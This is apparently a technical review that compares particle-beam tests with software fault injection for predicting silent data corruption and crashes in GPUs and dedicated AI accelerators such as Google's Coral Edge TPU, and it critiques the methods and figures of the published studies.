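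The two beam tests produced too little data to show whether the agreement extends to silent errors. Only 40 of the 100,000 injected faults gave a wrong result without stopping the program. At that rate, the beam tests together would have produced about 0.1 silent errors, and they produced none.

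## Does software-level injection match beam results on GPUs?

The designers of Trikarenos could simulate their chip gate by gate because they had its complete design. Outside researchers don't have the complete design of a commercial GPU, so they corrupt instructions on the real GPU. This gives only the probability that a wrong result affects the program. To predict a failure rate, they also need to know how often particles corrupt each kind of instruction, which they measure in a beam.

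*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (Hari, Rech and colleagues, 2020) combined the two measurements for a Tesla K40 and checked the predictions against beam tests of four ordinary programs. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) made a much larger comparison that included neural networks. It tested the K40c, from Nvidia's older Kepler generation, and the Titan V and V100, from the newer Volta generation.

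The researchers count 15 programs, although their table names only 13. Most are sorting, matrix and scientific programs, and two are the object detectors YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The tests took 1,224 hours of beam time. The researchers also injected more than 50,000 faults for each generation's instruction set, which took about 350 GPU hours.

### Building a prediction from single instructions

The researchers first measured a FIT rate for each common kind of instruction, using small test programs, called micro-benchmarks, that do almost nothing but repeat one instruction. In the addition test, every thread performs 100 million additions in the beam, with enough threads to occupy all the GPU's adders. The program compares the result with the correct one. Another test fills the registers with a known pattern, waits a second, and counts the bits that have flipped.

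On the K40c, integer instructions failed about four times as often as 32-bit floating-point ones. On Volta, tests of the tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single operation, had 9 to 12 times the failure rate of an ordinary multiply-add test.

The second step is to inject faults with SASSIFI and NVBitFI to measure the SVF for SDCs (called an AVF in the paper) of each kind of instruction.

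The third step is profiling. Nvidia's tools record what share of a program's instructions are of each kind and how busy the program keeps the GPU. The researchers used two measures of activity: the number of instructions completed per cycle (IPC), and occupancy, the number of active threads as a fraction of the maximum. They then combined everything:

predicted SDC rate = IPC × occupancy × sum over instructions (share of program × SVF × FIT rate) + sum over memories (bits used × AVF × FIT rate per bit)

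With ECC on, they set the memory sum to zero, because ECC corrects single flips.

Suppose 60% of a program's instructions are multiply-adds and 20% are integer additions, and beam tests give fault rates of 10 FIT for the multiply-adds and 40 FIT for the additions. If injection shows that 50% of multiply-add faults and 25% of addition faults cause SDCs, they contribute 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 FIT and 0.2 × 0.25 × 40 = 2 FIT. The remaining 20% of the instructions have no measured rate and add nothing. With an IPC of 2 and an occupancy of 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so the total for arithmetic is 5 FIT. Suppose the program also keeps a megabyte of data in registers, which have a fault rate of 100 FIT per megabyte. If 20% of those faults cause SDCs, memory adds 20 FIT. The prediction is then 25 FIT without ECC and 5 FIT with it.

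One step in the published calculation is questionable. A micro-benchmark checks its result only at the end, so later operations can hide some faults. In injection tests, more than 70% of faults survived to the check. The original fault rate is the measured rate divided by the surviving share, but the paper describes multiplying them. If the rates were calculated that way, some of the floating-point rates could be too low by up to a factor of two.

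Hari and colleagues also accounted for instructions per cycle (IPC). A micro-benchmark with a higher IPC has more errors, so they divided each beam error rate by the micro-benchmark's IPC before multiplying by the program's IPC. The formula in *Demystifying GPU Reliability* does not include this division.

### How close were the SDC predictions?

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that most of the SDC predictions were within a factor of five of the measured rate. That is a wide range, since a prediction of 10 FIT would be within a factor of five of any true rate between 2 and 50 FIT.

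The predictions also tended to be too low (25 of 38). One would expect this because each prediction is a sum with missing terms. The measured instructions make up just over 70% of those the programs execute, and the injectors cannot reach the schedulers or the other hardware that manages threads.

Predictions were better on average with ECC off, because memory then causes most SDCs and its contribution is easy to calculate from the number of bits and the rate per bit. On the K40c, turning ECC on cut the average SDC rate by a factor of up to 21. The remaining errors came from the arithmetic units and from hardware that the formula leaves out, so the omissions had a larger effect on the predictions.

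The formula did worst on programs that use little of the GPU. NW, which aligns DNA sequences, had an IPC of 0.2 and an occupancy of 0.08 on the K40c, so its multiplier was 0.016, compared with about 3.7 for HotSpot, the heat simulation. The formula therefore predicted almost no arithmetic errors for NW, but the beam still produced errors. The researchers suspect faults in thread and memory management. They report that the K40c predictions were far too low for NW and CCL, a program that labels connected regions. Two bars on their chart for this GPU, probably for these programs, go off the scale at 142 and 167 times.

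For the 16-bit version of HotSpot on Volta, the prediction was instead 27 times too high. NVBitFI could not inject faults into 16-bit instructions at the time, so the researchers used the probabilities for 32-bit ones. They suggest that HotSpot's repeated calculations smooth out many of the errors.

The 2020 study found better agreement, but its test was weaker. All four predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the beam results, but the interval for Lulesh, the fluid simulation, was so wide that it would have been hard for a prediction to fall outside it.

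That study makes a good case for combining the two measurements. When Hari and colleagues assumed that every corrupted instruction caused an SDC, their estimates for six programs were more than ten times the combined ones. When they used injection alone, two of the five programs that appeared most vulnerable were not among the top five in the combined estimates.

### Why the published averages look better than the predictions

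*Demystifying GPU Reliability* gives each prediction a score, such as +3 if the measured rate is three times the prediction, or −3 if the prediction is three times the measured rate. It then averages these scores, so errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, one prediction ten times too low and another ten times too high would have an average score of zero.

In a later summary of the same work, *Understanding and Improving GPUs’ Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation* by Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech gives the averages without their signs.

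| GPU and injector | ECC | Average with signs | Average without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K40c, SASSIFI | Off | 0.5 | 5 |
| K40c, NVBitFI | Off | 1.8 | 6 |
| K40c, SASSIFI | On | 7.9 | 11 |
| K40c, NVBitFI | On | 2.7 | 8 |
| Volta, NVBitFI | Off | −2.2 | 5 |
| Volta, NVBitFI | On | 10.2 | 10 |

Predictions in the first row's group were typically off by about a factor of five, even though the 0.5 looks like near-perfect agreement. No single prediction could score 0.5, because a perfect one scores 1.

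Even the averages that ignore sign seem to leave out the worst cases. The K40c group with ECC on contains at most 13 programs, so a single score of 142 or 167 would raise its average above 11. Either the averages exclude those two bars or they are not ordinary averages.

The last row is the most relevant to neural networks in data centres, because every program in that group was either a GEMM or YOLOv3, running on the newer hardware with ECC on. The two averages are almost the same, which means that nearly all the predictions were too low, with few overestimates to offset them. The measured SDC rate in this group was on average ten times the prediction.

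### The two object detectors

On the K40c without ECC, the predicted and measured SDC rates differed by more than a factor of five for both YOLO networks. The measured rate was 12 times the prediction for YOLOv2 and one-seventh of the prediction for YOLOv3.

These errors would especially mislead an engineer choosing between the two detectors. If both had the same SDC rate in the beam, the predicted rate for YOLOv3 would be 84 (12 × 7) times as high as the predicted rate for YOLOv2.

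Both networks use Nvidia's precompiled libraries, which neither injector could corrupt on Kepler. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore used the probabilities they had measured by injection on Volta for Kepler as well. They justify this by noting that SASSIFI and NVBitFI gave results only 18% apart on average for other programs on the K40c.

That comparison used two injectors on one GPU, so it does not show that a network responds to faults the same way on different GPUs. Nvidia tunes its matrix multiplication code to the device, the input size and the number format. The 18% is also an average, and for CCL the two injectors differed by a factor of 2.6. But even an error that large in the borrowed values would explain only a small part of the factor of 84.

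The two methods may also have counted errors differently. The paper says that some faults that reach a network's output do not count as errors because they leave the classification unchanged. It does not say whether the beam tests followed the same rule. If they counted every changed number in the output, the predictions would be too low, which could help explain the YOLOv2 result but not the YOLOv3 one.

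### Why injection misses most crashes

The predictions for DUEs were far worse. The table shows how many times higher the measured DUE rate was than the prediction, on average.

| GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| K40c | 120 | 629 |
| Volta | 60 | 46,700 |

The gap between fault-injection predictions and beam results depends so heavily on the GPU and on ECC that an engineer cannot correct for it by multiplying every prediction by the same number.

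An instruction-level injector can cause a crash, for example by corrupting a number that the program then uses as an address. However, many crashes in the beam do not start with a wrong instruction result. In one of Hari and colleagues' simplest tests, an integer-addition program that hardly used the GPU's memory, 71% of the recorded events were hangs or crashes. Across their tests, most hangs and crashes happened before the GPU had started running the program's function, when there was no instruction for an injector to corrupt. The researchers attribute these failures to circuits that the whole GPU depends on, such as those that handle communication with the host computer.

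In *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues traced the causes of DUEs by reading the GPU's last error code after each failure. With ECC off, most DUEs were illegal memory accesses, which an injector can reproduce. With ECC on, illegal accesses made up less than 8% of DUEs on Kepler and less than 2% on Volta. Most of the rest were double-bit errors reported by ECC, failures to launch a function on the GPU, and system crashes whose cause the researchers could not identify.

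Two sorting programs show how much communication with the host can affect the ratio of DUEs to SDCs. Mergesort repeatedly exchanges data with the host, and on the K40c without ECC its DUE rate was 4.4 times its SDC rate. Quicksort launches new work from inside the GPU and, given the same input, had many more SDCs than DUEs. YOLOv3 behaved like Mergesort, with 5.1 times as many DUEs as SDCs. It has more than 100 layers, and the host launches several GPU functions for each one.

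Part of the 46,700-fold gap arose because the beam also hit Volta's main memory. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues report that a mixture of temporary, intermittent and permanent faults in this memory made double-bit errors very likely. Permanent damage from an intense beam is not a soft error, so the gap in normal use is probably smaller. The prediction could not account for DUEs from these double-bit errors because it sets the contribution of memory to zero when ECC is on. On the K40c, where the beam missed the main memory, the measured rate with ECC on was still 629 times the prediction.

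Crash percentages from injection into language models have the same problem. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* reports what happens after a fault reaches a register. Its percentages do not include launch failures or crashes in the host interface, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a GPU running a language model would crash.

### A repeat with one program

*Assessing the Impact of Compiler Optimizations on GPUs Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a K40 with ECC on, using GEMM rather than a neural network. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and its settings change which instructions it produces. The researchers tried four settings in each of two compiler versions and reused the instruction rates from 2021. They compiled the GEMM program themselves, so they could inject faults into it without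 borrowing values from another GPU.

The rates in the table are relative to the lowest one measured in the beam.

| Compiler version | Setting | Predicted SDC rate | Measured SDC rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | Fewest registers | 2.41 | 3.24 |
| 10.2 | No optimisation | 3.37 | 3.97 |
| 10.2 | Some optimisation | 2.32 | 4.09 |
| 10.2 | Full optimisation | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| 11.3 | Fewest registers | 2.47 | 3.13 |
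| 11.3 | No optimisation | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| 11.3 | Some optimisation | 2.30 | 2.11 |
| 11.3 | Full optimisation | 2.43 | 2.99 |

Seven of the eight predictions were within a factor of two of the beam results, and the worst was 3.3 times too high. This is much closer than most of the 2021 results, though it covers only one program.

The predictions were no help in choosing a setting. They put 14 of the 28 possible pairs of settings in the right order, which is no better than chance. Six of the eight predictions lie between 2.30 and 2.47, so a small error is enough to swap them. But a near tie does not explain the largest mistake, which was for unoptimised code from version 11.3. It had the second-highest predicted rate and the lowest measured one.

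The formula predicted much larger effects for other programs. The predicted SDC rate of Lava, a molecular simulation, varied so much between compiler settings that its standard deviation was about as large as its mean. The beam tests covered only GEMM, so they do not show whether those effects are real.

### The prediction still needs a beam

This kind of prediction cannot replace beam testing, because the instruction rates come from a beam, but it can reduce beam time. Hari and colleagues point out that engineers need to measure the instruction rates only once for each GPU generation and can then estimate the SDC rate of any program by injection. Their 115,000 injections took about 250 hours on one GPU.

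Researchers have since combined beam testing and software injection in a similar way for larger networks. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers, image networks with the same basic design as language models, on two Nvidia GPU architectures. The work took more than 70 hours of beam time and more than 600 hours of software injection.

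Error rates measured on one GPU generation do not apply to the next. In the 2021 tests, the K40c's register file had about ten times the error rate of Volta's. For a GPU that does not exist yet, both the 2020 and 2021 studies suggest using a detailed simulation of the chip instead of beam testing.

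## Is one flipped bit a realistic fault for a neural network?

Most of the injection tests described so far flip one bit per run. Beam results seem to both support and contradict that choice. Bodmann and colleagues exposed the caches of two Arm processors to neutrons and read them back, and more than 95% of the errors were single flipped bits. But in their 2022 study of neural networks, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran matrix multiplication (GEMM) on GPUs in a neutron beam, and most of the wrong outputs contained several wrong numbers, sometimes in whole blocks. The error rate was low enough that nearly all of these blocks must have come from one particle each.

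The two results are compatible because the teams looked for errors in different places. Bodmann and colleagues counted flipped bits in memory. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues counted wrong numbers in the output, after the GPU had used the corrupted bit in its calculations. Whether a single flip is realistic therefore depends on where the injector puts it.

### How one bit spoils many numbers

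GEMM can spread an error by itself, without any fault in the GPU's control circuits. If C is the product of matrices A and B, each number in C is a sum of products:

C(i, k) = sum over j of A(i, j) × B(j, k)

Suppose a bit flip changes A(i, j) by δ. Then C(i, k) changes by δ × B(j, k) for every k, so the error spreads along row i of C. If the matrices are 2,048 by 2,048, one such flip can produce up to 2,048 wrong numbers. But a flip in the running sum for C(i, k) affects only that number.

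A single bit flip in a GPU's control circuits can also produce wrong results in many threads. The scheduler, for example, keeps a record of which threads in each 32-thread warp are active. If a particle flips a bit in that record, some threads may skip work they should have done, or do work they should have skipped.

Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*, measured how far such faults spread. They injected more than 1.5 million transient faults, one per run, into a register-transfer level (RTL) model of the G80, an old Nvidia design. They did not inject faults into the memories because they assumed ECC would protect them.

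| Where the fault starts | Average number of threads corrupted in a warp |
|---|---|
| Integer and floating-point units | 1 |
| Special function units, which compute sines and exponentials | 8 |
| Pipeline registers | 18 |
| Scheduler | 28 |

A fault in an ordinary adder affects one thread because each thread has its own adder. Threads share the few special function units, so a fault in the circuits that control those units can affect several threads. Most pipeline registers hold numbers for a single thread, but about 16% hold control signals.

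The researchers also simulated the multiplication of two 8-by-8 matrices, the block size their program uses to divide larger multiplications. Of the scheduler faults that caused an SDC, 55% corrupted all or nearly all of the 64 results. Pipeline faults most often corrupted a row. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management and Control Units* (2023) cites several other studies in which one transient fault in the scheduler or a shared unit affected more than one output.

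### The case for flipping one bit

Yang and colleagues defend using single-bit injection in their microarchitectural simulations. They argue that when a particle flips several bits, the bits are adjacent, so the particle can't corrupt two instructions, two threads or two hardware structures at once. They also cite studies in which single-bit flips contributed more to a chip's total vulnerability than multi-bit flips did.

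Their simulator can still produce many wrong outputs from one flip, because the corrupted bit stays in a register or cache, where the program reads it as often as it normally would. In one of their examples, three instructions calculate different memory addresses from the same register, so one flipped bit in that register can make all three addresses wrong.

This is a good argument for faults in memory, the only faults that Yang and colleagues inject. It would also apply to faults in a scheduler if the simulator included one. The RTL study also started with a single fault, and the simulated hardware spread it to other threads. But a software injector flips a bit in a finished result, after the point where the hardware could have spread the fault to other threads.

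The evidence on memory is also less settled than it appears from the 95% figure. *Investigating the limits of AVF analysis in the presence of multiple bit errors* (Maniatakos, Michael and Makris, 2013) cites radiation tests of chips made in 90- and 65-nanometre processes, in which up to 55% of the particle strikes that caused an upset flipped more than one bit. One of the Arm processors was also a 65-nanometre chip. The 55% is the highest value, not a typical one, and the studies may have counted errors differently. Two neighbouring cells can belong to different words, so a program that checks one word at a time may record one strike as two separate single-bit errors.

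### Four shapes of error in a matrix product

For the 2022 beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues chose matrices large enough to keep the whole GPU busy, 2,048 by 2,048 on the older Tesla K40 and 16,384 by 16,384 on the newer V100. They sorted the incorrect matrix products into four groups by the shape of the error pattern.

| Shape | Wrong numbers in the product | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
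| Single | One | Arithmetic or memory |
| Line | Several in the same row or column | Memory |
| Square | Four or more, arranged in a rectangle | Scheduling or synchronisation of threads |
| Random | Several, with no pattern | Not identified |

Square errors probably come from the way a GPU divides the work. To avoid slow accesses to main memory, it splits the matrices into tiles that fit in the cache of a streaming multiprocessor, one of the GPU's processing blocks. If some threads fail to wait for the others, or the scheduler sends a thread to the wrong multiprocessor, much of that multiprocessor's part of the product can be wrong. The error sources in the table are inferences, because the beam test recorded only the output.

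With ECC on, 32-bit GEMM had mainly single and square errors on both GPUs, because ECC corrects many of the memory faults that cause the other shapes. Tensor cores produced a larger share of single errors than ordinary instructions did.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues consider square errors potentially the worst for a neural network. The 2021 study had already found some evidence of this by corrupting 8-by-8 tiles inside two networks, using patterns seen in the RTL simulation that ranged from a single wrong row to a completely wrong tile. In LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, 20% of the tile errors changed the classification, while none of the single-value faults did. In the object detector YOLOv3, 15% of the tile errors were critical.

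LeNet may be unusually sensitive to a corrupted tile because it is small. Its layers have about 12,000 parameters on average, compared with about 100,000 in YOLOv3, so a single tile makes up a larger part of each layer's calculation.

### Injecting more than a bit flip

To imitate these errors without simulating the hardware, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues modified NVBitFI, Nvidia's instruction-level injector. They compared four fault models, or kinds of corruption that an injector can impose:

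- **Single bit flip:** one wrong bit in the result of one instruction.
- **Random value:** a random number in place of the result.
- **Warp random value:** random numbers in place of a result in all 32 threads of a warp.
- **Warp zero value:** zeros in place of a result in all 32 threads.

The two warp models are based on the RTL results for schedulers and other shared units. Each GEMM configuration received 644 injected faults of each kind.

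A single bit flip always produced one wrong number in the product, so it could not reproduce the lines and squares seen in the beam. The warp models reproduced squares much better. When GEMM used ordinary instructions, 99% of the errors from the warp models were square with 16-bit numbers and 95% with 32-bit numbers. With tensor cores, the shares were 95% with 16-bit numbers and 69% with 32-bit numbers.

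Even the random-value model, which corrupts only one thread, often affects two numbers in 16-bit GEMM. Volta GPUs can do two 16-bit operations at once and store both results in one 32-bit register, and the injector replaces the whole register. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues justify this by citing an earlier beam test in which faults in 16-bit instructions also corrupted both numbers.

They then injected 2,000 faults of each kind into YOLOv3 at each precision and compared the critical errors with those from the beam. The table shows the percentages they report as critical. The approximate values come from ratios in the paper. The paper gives no critical percentage for the warp zero model.

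| Source of the errors | 16-bit YOLOv3 | 32-bit YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Warp random value | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Mix of all four models | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The mix came close to the beam results at both precisions. The share of errors that were critical was 3.53 times as high with the mix as with single bit flips alone for 16-bit numbers, and 8.66 times as high for 32-bit numbers. Injecting only single flips would therefore have made YOLOv3's errors look much less dangerous than they were in the beam.

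The size of the wrong numbers seems to matter more than how many there are. With 32-bit numbers, injecting zeros into all 32 threads of a warp had a visible effect in only 4.0% of injections, compared with 2.9% for a single bit flip in one thread. A random value in one thread did far more harm. Trained networks usually tolerate a few missing numbers, but one very large number can outweigh the rest of a sum.

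### How strong is the match with the beam?

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the researchers injected faults only while YOLOv3 processed images that had already produced critical errors in the beam. Testing every image from the beam experiments would have taken too long.

Errors are more likely to change the detector's output on some images than on others. If the detector is barely confident enough to report a distant pedestrian, a small error can make that pedestrian's box disappear, while the box around a large, clear figure may survive the same error. An image that has already produced one critical error is therefore more likely than average to produce another. Using such images probably raised the critical share in the injection tests, whereas the beam percentages include errors on all the images. With randomly chosen images, the critical share in the injection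 tests might have been lower than in the beam tests.

The researchers used the same images for all the fault models, so the choice of images has less effect on the comparison between those models. The conclusion that single flips cause fewer critical errors than random values is therefore safer than the conclusion that the mix reproduces the beam.

The researchers also injected equal numbers of each kind of fault, but the paper does not show that these kinds are equally common in a real GPU. For the 32-bit network, the critical share ranges from about 3% to 50% depending on the fault model, so many different mixtures could match the beam's 27%. Averaging only the single-flip and warp random results, for example, also gives about 27%. To choose the proportions independently of the beam result, an engineer would need to know how often particles upset each part of the GPU and how often an upset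 there produces each kind of error.

The published percentages are also hard to reconcile with one another, because the paper does not make clear what they are percentages of. If they are shares of all injected faults, the 27% for the 32-bit mix is impossible, since only 25.7% of the injections had any visible effect. If they are shares of the SDCs, as in the beam results, 27% seems too low. The two random-value models caused about 93% of the visible errors, and at least 39% of their SDCs were critical, so the critical share for the mix should be at least 36% if nearly all the visible errors were SDCs.

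Even a perfect match would show only that injected errors were critical as often as beam errors, not that the two were similar in shape and size. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their injector cannot reach some hardware, such as memory buffers.

### Are random values realistic?

The RTL study that inspired the warp models gives a reason to doubt the random values. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured how far each wrong result was from the correct one, and the error was more than 100 times the correct value in fewer than 0.05% of cases. They warned that even flipping a random number of bits might be unrealistic.

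A random 32-bit pattern is usually much further from the correct number. Its eight exponent bits are equally likely to hold any value from 0 to 255, so if the correct result is close to 1, nearly half of all patterns represent a number more than 100 times too large in magnitude, an infinity or an invalid number.

The 2021 study instead drew the size of each error from the distribution it had measured in the RTL simulation. Corrupting a single value in YOLOv3 this way changed the output in 27% of injections, compared with 17% for single bit flips. These figures include tolerable errors, so they are not comparable with the shares of critical errors in the later study. But they suggest that injecting single bit flips underestimates the effect of a fault, even without the enormous numbers that random values produce.

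Most of the incorrect RTL results had about 24 wrong bits, apparently at random positions. In a 32-bit floating-point number, 24 random positions would usually include most of the exponent, so the error should often be very large. The paper does not explain how this fits with the small errors it reports.

### Wrong values in a modern GPU

The G80 is also a poor guide to current chips, partly because it has no tensor cores. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, simulated the individual logic gates of a much newer data-centre GPU, reduced to two streaming multiprocessors. The simulations covered 63 small programs that add, multiply or perform GEMM, and took more than three million simulator hours.

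In each test, the researchers fixed one signal at 0 or 1 for the whole run, as a manufacturing defect or wear might do, so these were not soft errors. They recorded about 25,000 SDCs and 28,000 hangs or detected errors. The SDCs contained about 600 million wrong values, which the researchers divided into three types.

| Wrong value | Share of wrong values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another valid but wrong number | 48.31% |
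| An infinity or an invalid number | 1.01% |

Single-bit errors made up less than 40% of the wrong numbers in the middle row, whichever part of the GPU had the fault. Tung and colleagues contrast this with reports from processors in Alibaba's data centres, where 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors affected one bit. In the GPU, flips were most common in the lowest bits of a number and least common in the exponent.

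Most of the zeros came from faults in control circuits, which can prevent a calculation from happening. The test programs filled their output memory with zeros before calculating anything, so a skipped calculation left a zero. In a neural network that reuses memory, the same fault might leave an old number instead.

The percentages are shares of wrong values, not of faults. On average, each SDC contained about 24,000 wrong values, and a control fault often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a multiprocessor's output. A few such faults can produce more wrong values than many arithmetic faults that each corrupt only a few. Half of the wrong values were zeros, but the share of faults that mainly produced zeros could be much smaller.

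Permanent and transient faults differ most in how far their errors spread. A stuck signal can corrupt every calculation that uses it, while a pulse from a particle usually lasts long enough to affect only one. The two kinds of fault may damage a single number in more similar ways, because a pulse passes through the same gates on its way to the result. Tung and colleagues did not test this, and they say engineers can represent transient faults by flipping bits in memory. However, the RTL study injected transient faults and also found that most wrong results had many wrong bits.

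Both simulations suggest that random values make individual errors too large. The warp models may also make the errors cover too little of the matrix, since they corrupt one result in each of 32 threads, while a scheduling fault can corrupt a much larger part. These two mistakes could partly cancel out, which is another way the mix could have matched the beam results without reproducing the real faults.

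Tung and colleagues propose replacing single bit flips with errors drawn from the distributions they measured in simulation. A software injector would choose between a zero, an infinity, an invalid number and a set of flipped bits according to how often each occurred in the simulation. It would also repeat the error at regular intervals through the output, because the wrong values often appeared every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions. The paper does not test this method on a neural network or compare it with beam results. Its distributions come from permanent faults, so using the method for soft errors would require new simulations with transient faults.

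## What do tests on dedicated AI chips show?

In a GPU, a fault in the scheduler can corrupt the work of many threads at once. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and many smaller AI chips multiply matrices on a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units, instead of dividing the work among threads. An error therefore spreads along the paths that data takes through the grid.

Engineers have exposed several dedicated AI chips to particle beams while the chips ran complete neural networks. The tests produced isolated wrong numbers, errors that persisted across many predictions, and interruptions that only a reboot could end.

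### How an error moves through the grid

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a common design in which each unit of the grid holds one weight. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one unit to the right per cycle, while running totals move down. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the total from above and passes the new total to the unit below. The total that leaves the bottom of a column is one number of the result:

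result for column c = sum over rows r of (input r × weight in row r, column c)

If the inputs are 3 and 2 and the first column holds the weights 4 and 5, the top unit passes down 12, the unit below adds 10, and the column produces 22. The 3 and 2 then move to the second column, which multiplies them by its own weights. If a matrix is larger than the grid, the chip processes it in blocks, and an accumulator under each column adds the partial results.

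If a 16-by-16 grid of units processes 100 rows of inputs with the same weights, the number of wrong results depends on what a particle hits.

| Value in which a bit flips | Wrong numbers in the result |
|---|---|
| A running total | One |
| An input as it reaches the fifth column | Up to 12, in one row |
| A weight, after 50 of the 100 rows have passed | Up to 50, in one column |

A fault in a control signal inside the grid can corrupt a wider area. But the grid has no threads for a scheduler to misplace and no memory addresses for a particle to corrupt, so the first wrong numbers tend to lie together in the block the chip is multiplying, whereas in a GPU they appear wherever the affected threads were working.

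### Which registers are the most sensitive?

Jonckers and colleagues simulated the whole calculation pipeline of an 8-bit accelerator at register-transfer level (RTL). In each run they flipped one randomly chosen register bit at a random cycle and compared the network's output with its fault-free output. The table gives the probability that a flip changed the predicted class, for the type of register where that probability was highest.

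| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Highest probability of a changed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

The accumulators were the most sensitive registers, followed by the registers for running totals. Both hold 32-bit numbers because a sum of many products needs more room than the 8 bits the chip uses for each input and weight. Flipping a bit of an 8-bit input changes it by at most 128, while flipping the top bit of a 32-bit total changes it by about two billion. The accumulators also hold their values for longer, which leaves more time for a particle to strike them.

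After the accumulator, the chip scales each total back down to 8 bits, which hides many errors. If a chip divides the total by 256, rounds it, and clips anything outside the range from −128 to 127, a flip that changes the total by 8 changes the scaled number by only 1/32, which usually disappears in the rounding. A flip that adds 1,048,576 to the total would add 4,096 to the scaled number, but clipping limits the result to 127. An 8-bit chip therefore can't pass on the huge numbers that a flipped exponent produces in floating point, though a wrong 127 can still change a prediction.

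Vinck and colleagues, from the same research group, also found 32-bit sums more sensitive than 8-bit values when they injected faults in software. It is less clear why LeNet was more fragile on CIFAR-10. Jonckers and colleagues think it was because LeNet was less accurate on that task, so a smaller error could change its answer. But the task changed along with the accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

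The percentages also assume that a fault has already hit the register. A 16-by-16 grid with one accumulator per column has 256 registers for running totals and only 16 accumulators, so particles would hit the running totals 16 times as often. The accumulators could therefore be the most sensitive registers and still cause fewer failures. The running totals became less sensitive in larger grids, but a larger grid has more of them, so they may not cause fewer failures overall.

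The simulation did not inject faults into the accelerator's memories, and it could not measure how often particles upset each register. Beam testing is needed to fill both gaps.

### Neutron tests of Google's small TPU

Google's Coral Edge TPU is a low-power chip for small devices such as cameras and robots. *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications* reports neutron tests of eight image networks and of single convolutions, the sliding-window operations that make up most of these networks. The chip had a high error rate, but most errors changed the convolution's output only slightly and left the detection or classification unchanged.

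In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (2025), Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare every patch with every other. They irradiated four TPUs at once at ChipIR with a 3-centimetre-wide beam. The small computers that controlled the TPUs stayed outside the beam, so the tests measured errors in the accelerator alone. The Coral TPU feeds its grid from a large set of input buffers that have no error protection.

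ViT-16, the larger of two standard vision transformers, had five times the error rate of ViT-8. It has twice as many attention heads (the parts that compare patches), and each head is larger. The researchers tested single heads of each size and found that head size had a negligible effect compared with the number of heads. In another family of networks, the EfficientFormers, the largest model had a similar error rate to the smallest despite being about 2.6 times the size.

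The researchers also ran parts of the networks separately. The transformer layer had the highest error rate, but errors in the patch embedding, the first step, which turns patches into lists of numbers, were more likely to change the predicted class. An engineer deciding which part to protect has to consider both how often errors occur and how likely they are to change the prediction.

The paper equates its 266 hours of beam time with more than 258 billion years of natural exposure. At the flux it reports, the figure should be 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years.

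### Rectangles of wrong numbers

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026) extended the TPU tests to neutrons, protons and heavy ions. The total exposure equalled 104 million years on Earth and more than 1,000 years in space. Faults corrupted localised rectangular regions of the layers' output tensors, whereas most fault injectors flip a single bit.

This is roughly what one would expect from the grid, since a wrong input spoils part of a row and a wrong weight spoils part of a column, and both are thin rectangles. A control fault could produce a thicker one. The shape alone does not identify the hardware that failed, because different faults can leave the same rectangle. For example, a wrong column could come from a weight that changed inside the grid or from one that was already wrong when it arrived.

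Common software injection methods do not reproduce this error pattern. Flipping a bit in one output number corrupts too little, while flipping a bit in a weight before a convolution starts can corrupt too much, because the software then uses the wrong weight at every position in the image. On the chip, a weight that changes inside the grid affects only the calculations that remain before the chip loads the next weights.

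The team built an injector called TPU-FI to imitate the beam results. Sadati Seyedmahaleh (2025) explains in *Reliability analysis of deep learning accelerators via software-level fault injection* that TPU-FI takes its fault models from beam tests of Google TPUs and builds them into TensorFlow kernels, the functions that carry out a network's operations. The rest of the network runs as ordinary software. Each injection therefore starts with an error pattern that particles produced in a real TPU, and the engineer does not need Google's chip design.

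### How good is a factor of 1.7?

TPU-FI's predicted failure rates were within a factor of 1.7 of the beam results on average. In the GPU comparison by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, the predicted rates of silent data corruption (SDC) were off by average factors of 5 to 11.

Part of the improvement may come from the chip. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues describe the Coral TPU as largely a functional unit, meaning that most of its hardware performs calculations, and note that particles cause wrong data more often than interruptions. A GPU has more scheduling and control hardware that a software injector cannot reach.

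The two predictions also started from different information. The GPU team measured error rates for single instructions and used them to predict the behaviour of whole programs. TPU-FI's developers gave it error patterns already seen in a TPU's output, so they skipped the hardest step, working out how a hardware upset produces a set of wrong numbers.

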